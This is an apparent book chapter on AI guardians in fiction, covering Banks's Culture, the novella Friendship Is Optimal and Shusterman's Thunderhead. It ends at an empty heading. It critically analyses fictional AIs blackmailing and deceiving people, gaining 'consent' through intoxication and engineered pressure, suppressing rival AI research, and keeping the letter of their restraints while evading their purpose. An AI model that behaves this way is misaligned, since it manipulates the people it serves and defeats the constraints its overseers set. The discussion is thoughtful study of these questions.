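Dick's leadys have to hide that they run the world, but everybody in the Culture knows that machines run things, and few people mind. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks described this society in ten books between 1987 and 2012. About thirty trillion people live there, most of them on Orbitals, artificial rings some three million kilometres across that circle stars. They have no money and no need to work, and they usually live for 350 to 400 years. Each starship and most large habitats have a Mind, an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. Banks explains in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) that a ship's Mind doesn't need a crew, so the people on board have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

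The Culture has no laws. People who behave badly stop getting invitations to parties, or find sarcastic anonymous articles about themselves on the information network. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a slap-drone, a machine that follows him for life to make sure he never kills again. Banks says nothing else is compulsory. Anyone may propose a vote on any issue, and everyone with a reasonable claim to be affected may take part, machines included. A Mind or another machine usually carries out the decision. Characters in several of the novels wonder whether the Minds also influence how people vote.

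By custom, a Mind may not read a person's thoughts without permission, although it easily could. This rules out the method Giskard used. In *Excession* (1996), a ship named the *Grey Area* reads minds anyway, to find people who took part in genocides and make them suffer for it. Other ships avoid it and give it an obscene nickname, but nobody stops it, and the Culture's secret service still uses it to carry an agent. Disapproval restrains only Minds that care what others think of them. Nearly all of them seem to, but outsiders can't count on it. In a later novel, an enemy of the Culture visits with his memories of his mission suppressed, in case a Mind looks.

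The Culture deals with other societies through an organisation called Contact, whose covert branch is Special Circumstances. Banks says Contact wants to help other civilisations develop their own potential without luring away their best people or turning them into small copies of the Culture. It interferes, openly or secretly, when it thinks the circumstances justify it.

### How a bored man brings down an empire

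*The Player of Games* (1988) follows one of these operations through a man who doesn't know its purpose. Jernau Gurgeh, the Culture's most celebrated player of board games, is bored. Contact invites him on a long journey but won't explain it unless he agrees to go. Green Man Review's *Iain M. Banks's The Player of Games* recounts that he refuses at first. So far, Contact has kept to the custom that nothing is compulsory.

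Gurgeh has befriended Mawhrin-Skel, a drone (a small robot with roughly human intelligence) that Special Circumstances supposedly rejected because of its unstable personality. While playing a game against a talented young woman, Gurgeh sees a chance of a perfect win, which nobody in the Culture has ever achieved, and the drone offers to help him cheat. He accepts and still misses the perfect win. The drone has not forced him, and it did not need to read his mind, because anyone who knew him could see how badly he wanted to be the first to do something.

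The drone then reveals that it has a recording and will expose him unless he accepts Contact's offer and gets the drone back into Special Circumstances. In a society without money or prisons, the worst it can threaten is that people will think less of him. The Culture enforces its manners the same way, so the drone is threatening him with the normal penalty for something he really did. He can still refuse and live with the disgrace, much as Underhill could refuse the humanoids and go bankrupt. Contact itself has only repeated a polite invitation, and anyone who finds out about the blackmail will blame the drone, a bitter outcast.

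Gurgeh agrees and spends two years travelling to Azad, a cruel empire in a neighbouring galaxy, learning on the way the enormously complicated game that the empire is named after. Success in the game determines everyone's position there, from clerk to emperor. Gurgeh goes willingly, even eagerly, but Contact lets him think of his visit as diplomacy when it has planned something different. In *The Player of Games by Iain M. Banks* (2010), the critic Abigail Nussbaum explains that the Culture doesn't conquer Azad because it has concluded that doing so would kill many people and leave the survivors hating their conquerors more than their old rulers.

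The players think the game reflects real life, so whoever plays best deserves to rule. A foreigner who beat them all after two years' study would discredit this idea. Azad's officials try to kill Gurgeh, then to trap him in a scandal, and finally make him help fake news reports that he has lost. At one point he really is about to lose and calmly accepts it. Then he tours the capital's slums with Flere-Imsaho, the drone that Contact sent as his companion. He sees people dying in gutters and a crowd idly watching a gang beat members of a minority. He goes back to the board and plays as he never has before. The slums are real and nobody has lied to him about them, but anyone who wanted him to win could hardly have chosen a better time to show them to him.

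In the final, Gurgeh faces the emperor, Nicosar, and realises he has been arranging his pieces like the Culture, as a net with no leader. Facing defeat, Nicosar has the castle set on fire around them and shoots at Gurgeh. Flere-Imsaho deflects the shot, which kills Nicosar, and later won't tell Gurgeh whether it meant to kill him. The empire collapses without any further action by the Culture. The Culture has behaved correctly by its own standards, since it sent one guest, who competed under Azad's rules, and a bodyguard that protected him.

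Flere-Imsaho then tells Gurgeh that he was a piece in a much larger game, but Gurgeh never learns that Flere-Imsaho is also Mawhrin-Skel, the drone that blackmailed him. The narrator reveals this in the novel's last lines by signing off with both names. The drone has been at Gurgeh's side throughout, working for Special Circumstances.

The Culture's customs restrict its methods, barring conquest, compulsion and mind-reading. Special Circumstances gets what it wants through temptation, shame and a walk arranged at the right moment. Unlike Asimov's Machines, it explains itself afterwards, at least in part.

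The deception is partly defensible. Azad's rulers torture people and subjugate neighbouring species, and Gurgeh's embarrassment and two or three dangerous years look minor by comparison. He also gets the match of his life. But Nussbaum, who enjoyed the book, is uneasy that Banks makes the empire so vile that nobody could doubt the Culture's right to topple it. The ending persuades us that the plan was worth it partly because Banks stops the story there and tells us very little about how ordinary Azadians fared in the collapse.

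### Earth as the control case

In Banks's novella "The State of the Art" (1989), Contact finds Earth in 1977, with nuclear weapons, famines and several wars in progress, and decides not to intervene. The crew of a ship called the *Arbitrary* have been living among us in secret, and one of them, Diziet Sma, wants the Culture to step in. The ship tells her that Earth will be a control, like the patients in a medical trial who don't get the drug, so that Contact can compare what happens here with what happens on the planets it changes.

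The ship's restraint is almost comic. It could drown out every broadcast on Earth, but it sends the BBC a postcard requesting David Bowie's "Space Oddity", which the BBC doesn't play.

If the Minds could reliably forecast a civilisation's future, they would not need a control planet. They could compare what they saw on Azad with what they knew would otherwise have happened. They leave Earth alone because they don't fully trust their predictions, which is to their credit. Effect-based rules are difficult to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without the guardian, and a planet left alone offers the best available answer to that problem. It is only a rough answer, because no two planets are alike and Contact would need many untouched ones.

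But once the *Arbitrary* is in orbit, doing nothing is also a decision about what happens to four billion people. A robot bound by Asimov's First Law could not make that decision, because it would have to stop the nearest injury. In a medical trial, patients agree to the risk of getting a placebo, and doctors end the trial early if the drug plainly works, but nobody asked Earth for its consent. Contact could argue that asking would have spoiled the comparison, since a visit from a starship would change humanity. It could also argue that humans were entitled to find their own way. That is a better reason than the need for data, because it would still apply if the Minds' records were complete.

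Sma's colleague Linter decides to stay on Earth for good and has the ship alter his body to be like ours. The ship thinks he is wrong but lets him do it. He dies soon afterwards in a street robbery in New York, losing perhaps three centuries of life because the ship respected his choice. A Williamson humanoid would have taken him home by force and treated his liking for New York as a delusion.

### The war on Chel

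In *Look to Windward* (2000), a Culture intervention went wrong. The Chelgrians, a powerful species, had lived for thousands of years under a caste system that treated those at the bottom as barely people. The Culture secretly manipulated their politics until a low-caste candidate won high office and began reforms. The lower castes then gained control of the army and used it to take revenge. The war stopped only after the Culture admitted what it had done. Publishers Weekly's review of the novel puts the dead at five billion. Andy Johnson, who hosts a podcast on classic science fiction, gives four and a half billion, in a war of about fifty days.

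This is the clearest evidence against a guardian's foresight in any of the seven cases. The Minds were far cleverer than the Chelgrians, had good intentions, and had done this many times before. John Aegard, reviewing the novel for Strange Horizons, says that even all that thinking power can't guarantee a good result. But in *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the Minds had worked out well in advance how they would win an enormous war. Perhaps a war between fleets is easier to predict than how people will use an army after centuries of humiliation.

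*Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), also by Nussbaum, argues that the Chelgrian case is less damaging than it looks, because a plan that kills billions is easy to condemn. The harder question is whether the Culture should interfere even when everything goes right, since other societies might have found their own way to equality. She also thinks the Chelgrians were never going to change by themselves, because their ancestors, who really do control a heaven, enforce the castes from there. And she can't believe that Minds capable of the Azad operation would try to undo millennia of hierarchy by changing one person at the top. One character in the novel explains this by saying the Culture has become so blasé that it tries to interfere with as little effort as possible, for the elegance of it. If he is right, the Minds failed through overconfidence, which more intelligence wouldn't necessarily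 cure.

The Culture's confession was honourable, and the Machines would never have made one, but it also did some harm. The exiled Chelgrian composer Ziller points out that it let his people blame the war on foreigners and stop asking what was wrong with their caste system.

The Chelgrians' ancestors refuse to admit the war dead to heaven until an equal number of Culture citizens have died, so a grieving soldier, Quilan, travels to an Orbital called Masaq' to destroy the Mind that runs it. The Mind has known about the plot all along. It suspects that the plotters' mysterious allies are other Minds, who think the Culture has grown complacent. Like Multivac, it wants to die, because it is tired of living with what it did as a warship eight hundred years earlier, but it has made sure that nobody on the Orbital will die because of it. It and Quilan die together. No custom prevents Special Circumstances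 from then acting without subtlety, and it sends an assassin that turns into a swarm of insects and eats the priest behind the plot from the inside.

### Banks's defence

Roberts (2014) published an email interview in which Banks said that, from the beginning, the Culture had to be able to prove statistically, and not just assert, that its interference generally did good. Roberts asked whether the Chelgrian war showed that this approach was fundamentally flawed. Banks said it did not. He called the disaster "near-unique" and said it showed that "you'll never get it right every time". He said the Culture would add the failure to its figures and take fewer risks in future.

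Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose Contact has intervened 1,000 times. In 999 cases it saved 20 million lives, and in the other it caused five billion deaths:

999 × 20 million − 5 billion ≈ 15 billion lives saved

That is a strong case for interfering, but nearly all the harm comes from one rare event, and the rate of rare events is hard to estimate. If the true rate of disasters were four in a thousand, the gains and losses would cancel out, yet a run of 1,000 interventions would still show one disaster or none about 9 per cent of the time. Contact could therefore have a record this good while doing no net good, though a longer record would make that less likely. The 20 million is also an estimate of deaths that didn't happen. Contact can only get it by comparing its successes with planets it leaves alone, like Earth, so the Culture's defence depends on leaving some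 people to suffer.

Statistics also can't show that the Culture has the right to decide for other people. Chris Brown, a professor of international relations at the London School of Economics, discussed this problem in a 2001 article in *Millennium* subtitled "Intervention by a Liberal Utopia". Liberals believe that people should choose how they live, so they have clear reasons both to help the victims of a caste system and not to redesign another society. A Publishers Weekly reviewer suspects that Banks had American foreign policy in mind, since he dedicated the novel to Gulf War veterans.

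The Culture has better excuses for interfering than most real powers. It wants no territory or oil, and Banks told Roberts that it tries to help in situations "it did nothing to bring into being", though that is no longer true of Chel. Its own citizens could presumably vote to rein Contact in, but the Azadians and the Chelgrians have no vote and don't know there is anything to vote on.

### Whether people still matter

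In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (2009), Jacobs also treats the Culture as a liberal utopia, but argues that nobody can understand it without understanding the Minds. Yudkowsky goes further in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), calling the Minds the Culture's main problem. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who musters the army and defeats the witch, so that the four children who supposedly save Narnia make little difference.

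Yudkowsky objects to the Minds' superiority, not their manipulation. He imagines a reader who says that a better society would forbid big minds to meddle with small ones, and replies that Minds that kept this rule perfectly would still be better than people at everything important. According to Banks, the Culture's citizens justify their easy lives by its good works abroad, but the Minds could do that work faster without them. Yudkowsky sees the citizens as people who "need to be needed" and aren't. He would rather have no superintelligences around while existing people gradually become more intelligent themselves. If he is right, a rule against interference could not solve the problem, because the guardian's mere presence causes it.

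Several readers disagreed in the comments. One thought that people need something like the Minds to protect them from those who want power. Another pointed out that people still play competitive chess. A third recalled Ziller asking a Mind whether it could write music as good as his. The Mind replies that it could, but that this doesn't diminish his achievement, just as a climber's achievement is no smaller because a helicopter could have reached the summit.

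This works for music and chess, which people do for their own sake. It doesn't work for rescuing the victims of Azad, because if someone is lying injured on the summit, everyone should want the helicopter. Gurgeh seems to be an exception, since an empire falls because he wins, and a Mind's victory would have shown the Azadians nothing about people. But Special Circumstances chose him and decided what he would do. Nussbaum notes that in *Look to Windward* a Culture scholar discovers the plot against Masaq' on his own and sets out to warn everyone, but dies almost at once without affecting the outcome.

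Banks's citizens can leave the Culture, which gives them more say in their future than Susan Calvin thinks humanity ever had. Before the great war in *Consider Phlebas*, the Culture's ships and habitats voted on whether to fight. The losing side, which Banks says included millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals, declared itself neutral, and many of its people never came back. Anyone can also move to another civilisation, though they lose the Culture's technology, and Contact watches to see that they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals. It is hard to imagine the humanoids allowing either. The option to leave answers the charge that the Culture is a prison, but it does less to answer Yudkowsky, because someone who leaves still lives in a galaxy where the Minds decide which empires fall.

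Citizens can also refuse. The daughter whose parents steered her towards the local university will never know whether they would have given way if she had insisted on the other one. We do know what would have happened with Gurgeh, because Contact asked him to go and he said no.

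## CelestAI: a machine that must obtain consent

The maker of CelestAI, the machine in the online novella *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), programmed it so that it cannot move people into its world or alter their minds until they consent. Contact also needed Gurgeh's agreement to go to Azad, though only by custom, and he agreed after a drone blackmailed him.

Iceman, the novella's author, wanted to draw attention to the safety of advanced AI. In a notice on LessWrong, a forum that discusses the subject, he thanked readers for helping to edit the story. He borrowed the setting from *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*, a children's cartoon about talking ponies.

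According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, the toy company Hasbro hires a studio to make an online game based on the cartoon. The studio's head, Hanna, a leading AI researcher, builds an AI to run the game as the ponies' ruler, Princess Celestia, and gives it one drive, to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI later invents uploading, which moves a player's mind into the game permanently and destroys the body. The player wakes up in the land of Equestria as a healthy, ageless pony.

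Hanna won't be able to correct the machine later, so the wording of the limits she sets on it matters a great deal. In the second chapter, which the Russian translation titles *Глава 2. Мощности* (roughly "Computing power"), CelestAI asks her how processors work. She knows it will use the answer to redesign itself until she loses control of it. She also knows it will do what she programmed, even if that isn't what she wanted. She sends the manuals anyway because the Defense Department is playing with a power it doesn't understand, and she fears that its carelessness could wipe out humanity.

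### What counts as consent

CelestAI may not upload people or alter their minds unless they have agreed aloud or in writing, and may not coerce anyone into uploading. Both limits depend on definitions that Hanna wrote into the program.

CelestAI's program defines consent as little more than saying the right words. A surgeon normally has to make sure that a patient understands the operation, is capable of deciding and isn't under pressure, but CelestAI doesn't have to check any of these things. Lars, the studio's business consultant, goes to an Equestria Experience centre, where people upload, and gets drunk on a single virtual beer. The story hints that CelestAI has injected a good deal of alcohol into his blood. He agrees to upload, and the program treats this as valid consent.

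The definition of coercion is just as narrow. CelestAI may not force anyone directly, but it may arrange events so that people agree. When Lars complains that this is no different from force, CelestAI replies that its programming doesn't define it as coercion.

People who agree to upload also have their minds changed so that they can immediately walk on four legs, know how ponies behave in company and find other ponies attractive. Larger changes need a separate agreement. Lars, who becomes a pony called Hoppy Times, is miserable for his first month. He then learns that CelestAI could have altered his brain to make him enjoy it, but that he would have refused if it had offered this at the start. When he asks why CelestAI didn't lead him to want the alteration, it stares at him until he realises that it did.

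CelestAI accepts a drunk man's consent to be uploaded, but it judges requests to leave more strictly. It grants an uploaded person's request to die only if it is convinced that death would satisfy that person's values.

### Persuasion fitted to one person

CelestAI learns to predict people during the game's first public test, in which fifteen pairs of players sit in a computer lab while Hanna watches from behind a one-way mirror. When a student named James keeps looking at plants, CelestAI changes the landscape to put a teacher of herb-gathering in his path. If it has guessed wrong, it will try something else. At this stage it needs six servers for every player, which nobody can afford, so it sets out to design a cheap tablet, the PonyPad, and to make the game unplayable without one. Everyone who buys the game will take home a device connected to a machine that studies them.

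For James, this means a pleasant afternoon gathering herbs. His friend David is lonely and has no luck with women, and CelestAI uses the same skill to get him to upload. It tells him that most of the attractive women at college chase a minority of "bad boys", which the story never confirms. In the game, David defends a pony named Butterscotch from bullies, and the two fall in love. Once he has uploaded, CelestAI gives Butterscotch a mind of her own and removes the constant bullying from her past. The bullies seem to have been there so that David could rescue her.

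CelestAI offers other people different gifts. Many of the first to upload are dying, and it offers them health. Lars dislikes the deal that makes uploading possible, but he goes along with it because it will make him rich and let him take the credit. CelestAI also tries to prevent anyone from building a rival AI. It persuades as many capable programmers as it can to upload, and it deletes copies of Hanna's research from the web. Asimov's Machines had to ruin their opponents' careers, but CelestAI can remove potential rivals while making them happy.

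Friends who have already gone to Equestria are another reason to follow, though perhaps a weaker one than it seems, because CelestAI divides Equestria into shards, each designed around the person or people who live there. James ends up running a coffee shop that connects to David's shard only now and then. David spends most of his time with ponies that CelestAI has made for him, about twenty mares to every stallion.

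### How an emptying world changes the answer

Each person who uploads leaves the world outside a little worse, which makes the remaining people easier for CelestAI to persuade. People who do essential but unsatisfying jobs leave, and those who stay have to manage without their work. Lars finds that the fortune he has made from other people's uploading buys less and less as they go.

A small model shows how far this can lead. In a town of 1,000 people, everyone scores life in Equestria, as they imagine it, at 50. Their scores for life in the town, while everyone is still there, are spread evenly from 45 to 95, so about 20 people fall within each point. At first, only the 100 people who score the town below 50 want to leave.

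Now suppose that every 100 departures take 6 points off the town's score for everybody still there. After the first 100 have gone, the people who had scored the town between 50 and 56 would also rather leave, which makes another 120. Their going takes off a further 7.2 points, and so on:

| Wave | People who leave | Total gone | Points the town has lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| 2 | 120 | 220 | 13 |
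| 3 | 144 | 364 | 22 |
| 4 | 173 | 537 | 32 |
| 5 | 207 | 744 | 45 |
| 6 | 249 | 993 | 60 |

The last seven go in the next wave. If ten of the thousand had a reason to stay that didn't depend on their neighbours, such as a religious objection, those ten would remain and almost everyone else would still leave.

At the start, 900 people preferred the town to Equestria, and the town's average score was 70. Everyone ends up with an expected score of 50. The woman who loved the town most, scoring it 95, is still right to leave when she does, because by then the town is worth about 35 to her. Nobody has to lie to her, just as nobody had to lie to the Two Rivers traders who signed over their property one after another.

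Each wave here is 1.2 times the size of the one before, because 100 departures cost 6 points and each point sends away 20 people:

20 × 6 / 100 = 1.2

If 100 departures cost only 4 points, each wave would be 0.8 times the size of the last. The waves would shrink from 100 to 80 to 64 and eventually die out, with half the town gone:

100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500

So a fairly small difference in how badly each departure hurts the town determines whether half of it survives or none does. CelestAI could probably make that difference by keeping the hospital staffed and the lights on for people who stay. Hanna's rule doesn't require this, and a machine that wants everyone to upload has a reason not to.

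Equestria may be worth far more than 50 to the people who go, since CelestAI fits it to each of them. In that case the townspeople were wrong to hesitate, and the emptying of the town pushed them into something good. But the waves of departures would look the same if Equestria were worth 50, or much less than people expected.

### Which agreements are worth something

The terminally ill are among those whose consent is most convincing. CelestAI didn't make them ill, and they would soon have died anyway, so agreeing to upload is much like agreeing to a risky operation. But they need to know what they are agreeing to. A contributor to TV Tropes argues that everyone who uploads is dead and that Equestria contains only copies who don't realise it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a copy would be the same person, so nobody could give a dying patient a certain answer. CelestAI could at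 least explain that the question is open.

Rachel, a young girl with an abusive mother, runs away to an Equestria Experience centre and becomes a winged filly called Almond Tart. Few countries would let a child make such a large decision alone, but it is hard to wish that the centre had sent her home. Hanna's loose definition of consent does some good here, because a stricter one might have required her mother's permission.

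Lars was drunk when he said yes, so his consent fails any ordinary test. David's is harder to judge. He was sober, he knew he would become a pony, and he seems to be happy. People who think consent is valid if the person is informed and satisfied can point out that friends, employers and lovers all try to make themselves attractive, and that a man who arranges to bump into someone he likes hasn't wronged her. Rejecting David's consent would also mean overruling him for his own good, as the humanoids did to everyone.

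We normally take people's consent as a sign that an offer suits them because they would refuse one that didn't. As TV Tropes says, CelestAI is gaining so much influence over the outside world that it could arrange events to make almost anyone agree to upload, however reluctant they were. If it could get a yes to a bad offer as easily as to a good one, a yes is very little evidence that the offer is good. David's happiness afterwards is better evidence, though CelestAI has altered his tastes to suit his new body. Lars's contentment is weaker evidence than David's happiness, because CelestAI changed his brain to make him enjoy being a pony. He asked for the change, as people ask for antidepressants, but he did so after a bad month that CelestAI had planned.

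The last people to leave the town are sober, informed adults, and nobody has tampered with their minds. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, defends choices like theirs in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines twenty-six men and twenty-six women who all want to marry and largely agree about who is most desirable. The most popular pair marry, then the next, until the last man and woman can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick says they still choose voluntarily, because the others had a right to marry as they did. By the same reasoning, the town's nurse has a right to upload, even if her patients then have less reason to stay.

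Nozick's couples pair off without anyone planning it. If a matchmaker had brought about the first twenty-five weddings to leave the last two people with only each other, those two would have a complaint against the matchmaker, even though every bride and groom was willing. CelestAI is in the matchmaker's position. Nozick's defenders could reply that introducing willing people to each other violates nobody's rights, and on that view nobody wronged the last woman in the town, even though she lost her home.

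I find it hard to accept that no wrong has occurred, but a better definition of consent wouldn't prevent it. A rule requiring consent to be sober, informed and witnessed would have protected Lars but changed nothing in the table.

### Refusers, aliens and ponies made to order

CelestAI never uploads anyone who keeps refusing. After most people have gone, a few live on for some decades, and the last man on Earth dies without having agreed. Shortly afterwards CelestAI starts turning the whole planet into computing material. The consent rule has protected his mind and body to the end, but not his neighbours, his town or anything he might have wanted to leave behind. Another fan author, Defoloce, wrote *Always Say No*, a sequel about this period. According to TV Tropes' *Friendship Is Optimal* entry on the sequel, civilisation has nearly collapsed, and CelestAI enlists a former soldier named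 Greg to reach people who have finally become willing to upload.

The consent rule protects only beings that fit the definition of "human" in CelestAI's program. As CelestAI spreads through space, it finds an alien species that most people wouldn't call human but that meets the definition, and it brings them into Equestria. It breaks down other species for material, along with their planets. The Solarian robots in *Robots and Empire* attacked strangers for a similar reason, since they recognised people by their accent. CelestAI's definition determines both whose values it must satisfy and whose consent it must get, so species outside the definition have neither protection. Hanna didn't think of this when she wrote the limits.

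The consent rule does not cover the ponies that CelestAI creates. According to TV Tropes, Iceman has pointed out that CelestAI could satisfy the values of an uploaded rapist or serial killer by designing perfect victims, some of whom would enjoy what he did to them. Extending the rule to the ponies would hardly help, because CelestAI also decides what they want and could make them say yes.

### What readers have concluded

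Gwern, in *MLP*, reports that the novella split its readers about evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a horrifying dystopia. He says a typical reaction was that it would be hell but still better than the world we have. TV Tropes says that some readers needed to be told the story was meant as horror. Both groups can cite the same facts, that nearly everyone who uploads is healthy, safe and satisfied, and that CelestAI is destroying galaxies outside Equestria.

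In a thread called *Friendship is Optimal*, on a forum for a separate science fiction setting, the Eldraeverse, one writer thinks humanity got absurdly lucky with Hanna's AI compared with what usually happens to people who meddle with such machines. The writer adds that a benevolent AI in the Eldraeverse would also offer friendship and ponies to anyone who wanted them, but with "rather tighter consent rules". Humanity was indeed lucky, since another programmer in the novella accidentally creates an AI that would have released a plague to freeze everyone's face in a smile, and CelestAI destroys it in time.

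Others doubt that the story applies much to real AI. *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a post on the fan fiction site FIMFiction, objects that no existing system pursues a single programmed goal as CelestAI does, and that none is really an agent. The claim about agents has dated quickly, now that companies use AI agents for long tasks. The claim about goals has held up better, because developers mostly shape their systems by training rather than writing a goal into them as Hanna did.

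The novella also inspired stories by other authors, and *Ponyfeather Publishing Release* (2021) announced an anthology of them. At least one fan has tried to build a CelestAI to talk to. Irpan (2023), in *efnw 2023*, isn't sure this is the right reaction to the story, but found the result not that bad as long as the conversation stayed on ponies.

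## Shusterman's Thunderhead: an explicit ban on interfering

The Thunderhead, the artificial intelligence in Neal Shusterman's *Arc of a Scythe* trilogy for teenagers, has to keep out of one institution's affairs, whereas CelestAI needs each person's consent before uploading them. The trilogy consists of *Scythe* (2016), *Thunderhead* (2018) and *The Toll* (2019). The Thunderhead has replaced every government on Earth. It controls the weather and can hold more than fifteen billion conversations at once, so people talk to it as they would to a friend.

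Nobody in this world dies of illness or old age. Tiny machines in the blood, called nanites, dull pain and mend a broken arm within hours. Someone who falls off a building is only "deadish" until a revival centre repairs the damage, and some people jump for the thrill of it. Fire and acid are among the few things that damage a body too badly to repair. People also have as many children as they like, so an order of humans called scythes keeps the population down. Each scythe has a quota of people to kill, which they call gleaning, and gleaned people are not supposed to be revived.

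### The clause and its purpose

In a line quoted in a Simon & Schuster reading guide, the Thunderhead says, "under no circumstances may I take action against the scythedom". It can't even comment on what a scythe does, and scythes use it only as a database. LitCharts' *Surveillance, Corruption, and Justice* says that it can't watch scythes either, but the Thunderhead sees most of what they do, and the second novel opens with street cameras turning to follow a scythe.

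A second rule forbids the Thunderhead to speak to anyone classed as "unsavory", the novels' word for criminals and habitual troublemakers. Unsavories still have enough to live on, but the voice they have heard all their lives stops speaking to them.

Shusterman explains the first rule in more than one way. In *Scythe*, as LitCharts quotes it, people kept the job of killing for themselves because taking a life was "an act of conscience and consciousness", and nobody could prove that the Thunderhead had either. In the 2016 BookPage interview *Moral questions in Shusterman's utopia*, he credited the Thunderhead with realising that mortality was the one thing it should not control, and called the arrangement the separation of scythe and state. The Thunderhead agrees in the second novel, saying that choosing who lived and who died would have left it "both feared and adored, like emperor-gods of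 old".

Both reasons are good. People who aren't sure a machine has a conscience shouldn't let it decide whom to kill. Even if it has one, an authority that already runs the hospitals and the police would be very hard to resist if it also chose who died.

### What the scythes do with their freedom

The clause leaves the scythes answerable only to one another. Scythe Brahms kills a young woman in Omaha as a favour to a friend who wants to break up with her. Another scythe tries to wipe out a small Arctic people. The worst is Robert Goddard, who enjoys killing and thinks other scythes should enjoy it too. When the world council of scythes rules against him, he sinks its island, Endura, with the council and thousands of other people on it. Later he abolishes the quota. When someone rescues a prisoner from a public execution he has staged, he has the crowd of about 30,000 people gleaned instead.

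Goddard also destroyed two colonies in space, one of them the Mars colony where he grew up. People who could settle other planets would have had less need of scythes.

The clause protects the scythes' enemies too. Rowan Damisch, a failed apprentice, spends a year killing corrupt scythes and burning the bodies so that nobody can revive them. The Thunderhead sends a squad when ordinary citizens threaten violence, but it sends nobody after Rowan. The regional head of the scythes asks it for information about him and gets none. Simon Teen's *The Thunderhead Recap You Need Before The Toll Comes Out* (2019) suggests that the machine rather likes what Rowan is doing. By leaving him alone, the Thunderhead may have got something it wanted while keeping to both the letter and the purpose of the clause.

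### A reminder for Greyson Tolliver

Rowan's fellow apprentice, Citra Terranova, became a scythe and took the name Anastasia. She and her mentor, Scythe Curie, oppose Goddard's followers. In the second novel, the Thunderhead learns that somebody plans to kill them both, but it is forbidden to warn them.

The Thunderhead largely brought up eighteen-year-old Greyson Tolliver, whose parents neglected him, so he has enrolled at the academy that trains Nimbus agents, the Thunderhead's human civil servants. The academy suddenly drops him from all his classes and sends him to an agent named Traxler. According to SuperSummary's *Thunderhead*, Traxler says the Thunderhead wants to remind him of the rules about scythes, which offends Greyson because every child knows them. Traxler then mentions a "credible threat" to the lives of Curie and Anastasia, and adds that any student who warned them would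 face permanent expulsion.

Nobody has asked Greyson to do anything, and nothing Traxler told him is false. He thinks it over, finds the road the two scythes will take and steps in front of their car. As he lies dying, he warns them about a wire across the road ahead that would have set off an explosion. The revival centre brings him back, the academy expels him, and he becomes an unsavory, so the Thunderhead can no longer speak to him.

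The Thunderhead kept to the letter of the clause if "take action" means touching or contacting a scythe. It also respected the clause's main purpose, since it chose nobody to die and prevented two killings. But under the clause the scythedom rules itself, and the hint changed who might lead the region's scythes, because Curie, whom Greyson saved, later stands against Goddard for High Blade, their head.

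Greyson's choice was freer than Gurgeh's in *The Player of Games*, because Traxler told him the price in advance and nobody blackmailed him. But the machine that arranged the meeting had known him since childhood and could guess what he would do. It didn't need to be certain, either. Suppose it had given the same reminder to ten students, each with a 30 per cent chance of acting on it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would go is

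1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

Any of the ten could have stayed at home, and the warning would almost certainly have arrived.

The Thunderhead could easily have warned Curie in a sentence, but the ban on interfering prevented it. As a result, Greyson died painfully and lost his career and the company of the Thunderhead, the only parent who had looked after him.

### Officials who act for the machine

The plotters who set the trap are still at large, and the Thunderhead can't speak to Greyson, but Traxler can. He wipes Greyson's records and gives him a new identity as Slayd Bridger, an unsavory whose criminal past includes sending a bus off a drop with twenty-nine people on board. As Slayd, Greyson can get close to the plotters.

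This complies with the wording of the clause whether the Thunderhead told Traxler to do it or he worked out what it would like, because the machine itself takes no action against a scythe. But it undermines the clause's purpose more than the events on the road did. A state official is now running an undercover agent in a fight between two factions of scythes, and the separation was meant to leave such fights to them.

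The arrangement is also fragile. The plotters get a scythe to glean Traxler, the only person who knew Slayd's real identity, and the new official on the case believes the forged record. Greyson has fallen in love with Purity, one of the plotters, and learns only at the last moment that she and her friends plan to drench a theatre in acid while Curie and Anastasia are inside. He cuts the pipes in time, but a scythe gleans Purity, and both the scythes and the authorities start looking for him.

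He hides in a monastery of the Tonists, a religion devoted to sound, and begs the Thunderhead for a sign that it hasn't abandoned him. The Thunderhead reflects that it may not communicate directly with an unsavory, but "I do not have a law against signs and wonders" (Goodreads' *Thunderhead Quotes* has the whole passage). This is another case of the nearest unblocked strategy, though a gentle one. The rule presumably exists to make troublemakers feel the consequences of their actions, and comforting a boy who had done what the Thunderhead hoped he would do hardly defeats that purpose.

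### Making everyone unsavory

When Endura sinks, the Thunderhead screams through every loudspeaker on Earth. It then classes everyone as unsavory except Greyson, whose record it clears.

Hanna fixed CelestAI's definition of a human before she lost control of it, but the Thunderhead itself decides who counts as unsavory. It can therefore widen or narrow its own rule against speaking to unsavory people. By classing everybody as unsavory, it goes silent without giving up any other power. The Kirkus review of *The Toll* notes that it still runs the world. The Thunderhead may not talk to scythes, but Greyson can repeat to them whatever it tells him. One scythe whom Goddard sends to kill Greyson becomes his bodyguard.

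The Thunderhead's silence makes each remaining word far more powerful. In the opening chapter of *The Toll*, which AbeBooks' *Surrender to the Momentum* reproduces, three former Nimbus agents drag Greyson out of bed, tie him to a chair and plead with him to ask the Thunderhead what they should do. It answers "8.167, 167.733" and won't explain. The agents were once senior officials, one of whom ran the office for a whole region. They are now so desperate for a purpose that they will cross an ocean because of those two numbers.

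The Thunderhead knew about the kidnapping beforehand and let it happen, because the agents would believe in the kidnapping only if it was real. The Thunderhead assures Greyson that he was never in danger. He thinks it doesn't understand that being terrified is just as bad when the danger isn't real.

A guardian that works by hints needs people to guess what it means, and it can't choose who will guess. The Thunderhead also can't correct the conclusions other people draw. After Greyson becomes the Toll, the prophet of the Tonists, he tells some followers that their voices are music to his ears. An extreme sect takes this to mean that all other music is forbidden and smashes instruments. According to TV Tropes, members of such a sect later kill a High Blade at the urging of a Tonist who wants power for himself.

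The Thunderhead has kept the letter of both rules but not the purpose of the second, because a penalty for misconduct now falls on infants and on everyone who has behaved well. It seems to want humanity to take responsibility for letting the scythes become what they are, though it also needs time to decide what to do next. Either way, most of the people it punishes had no say over the scythes.

### A place the machine cannot see

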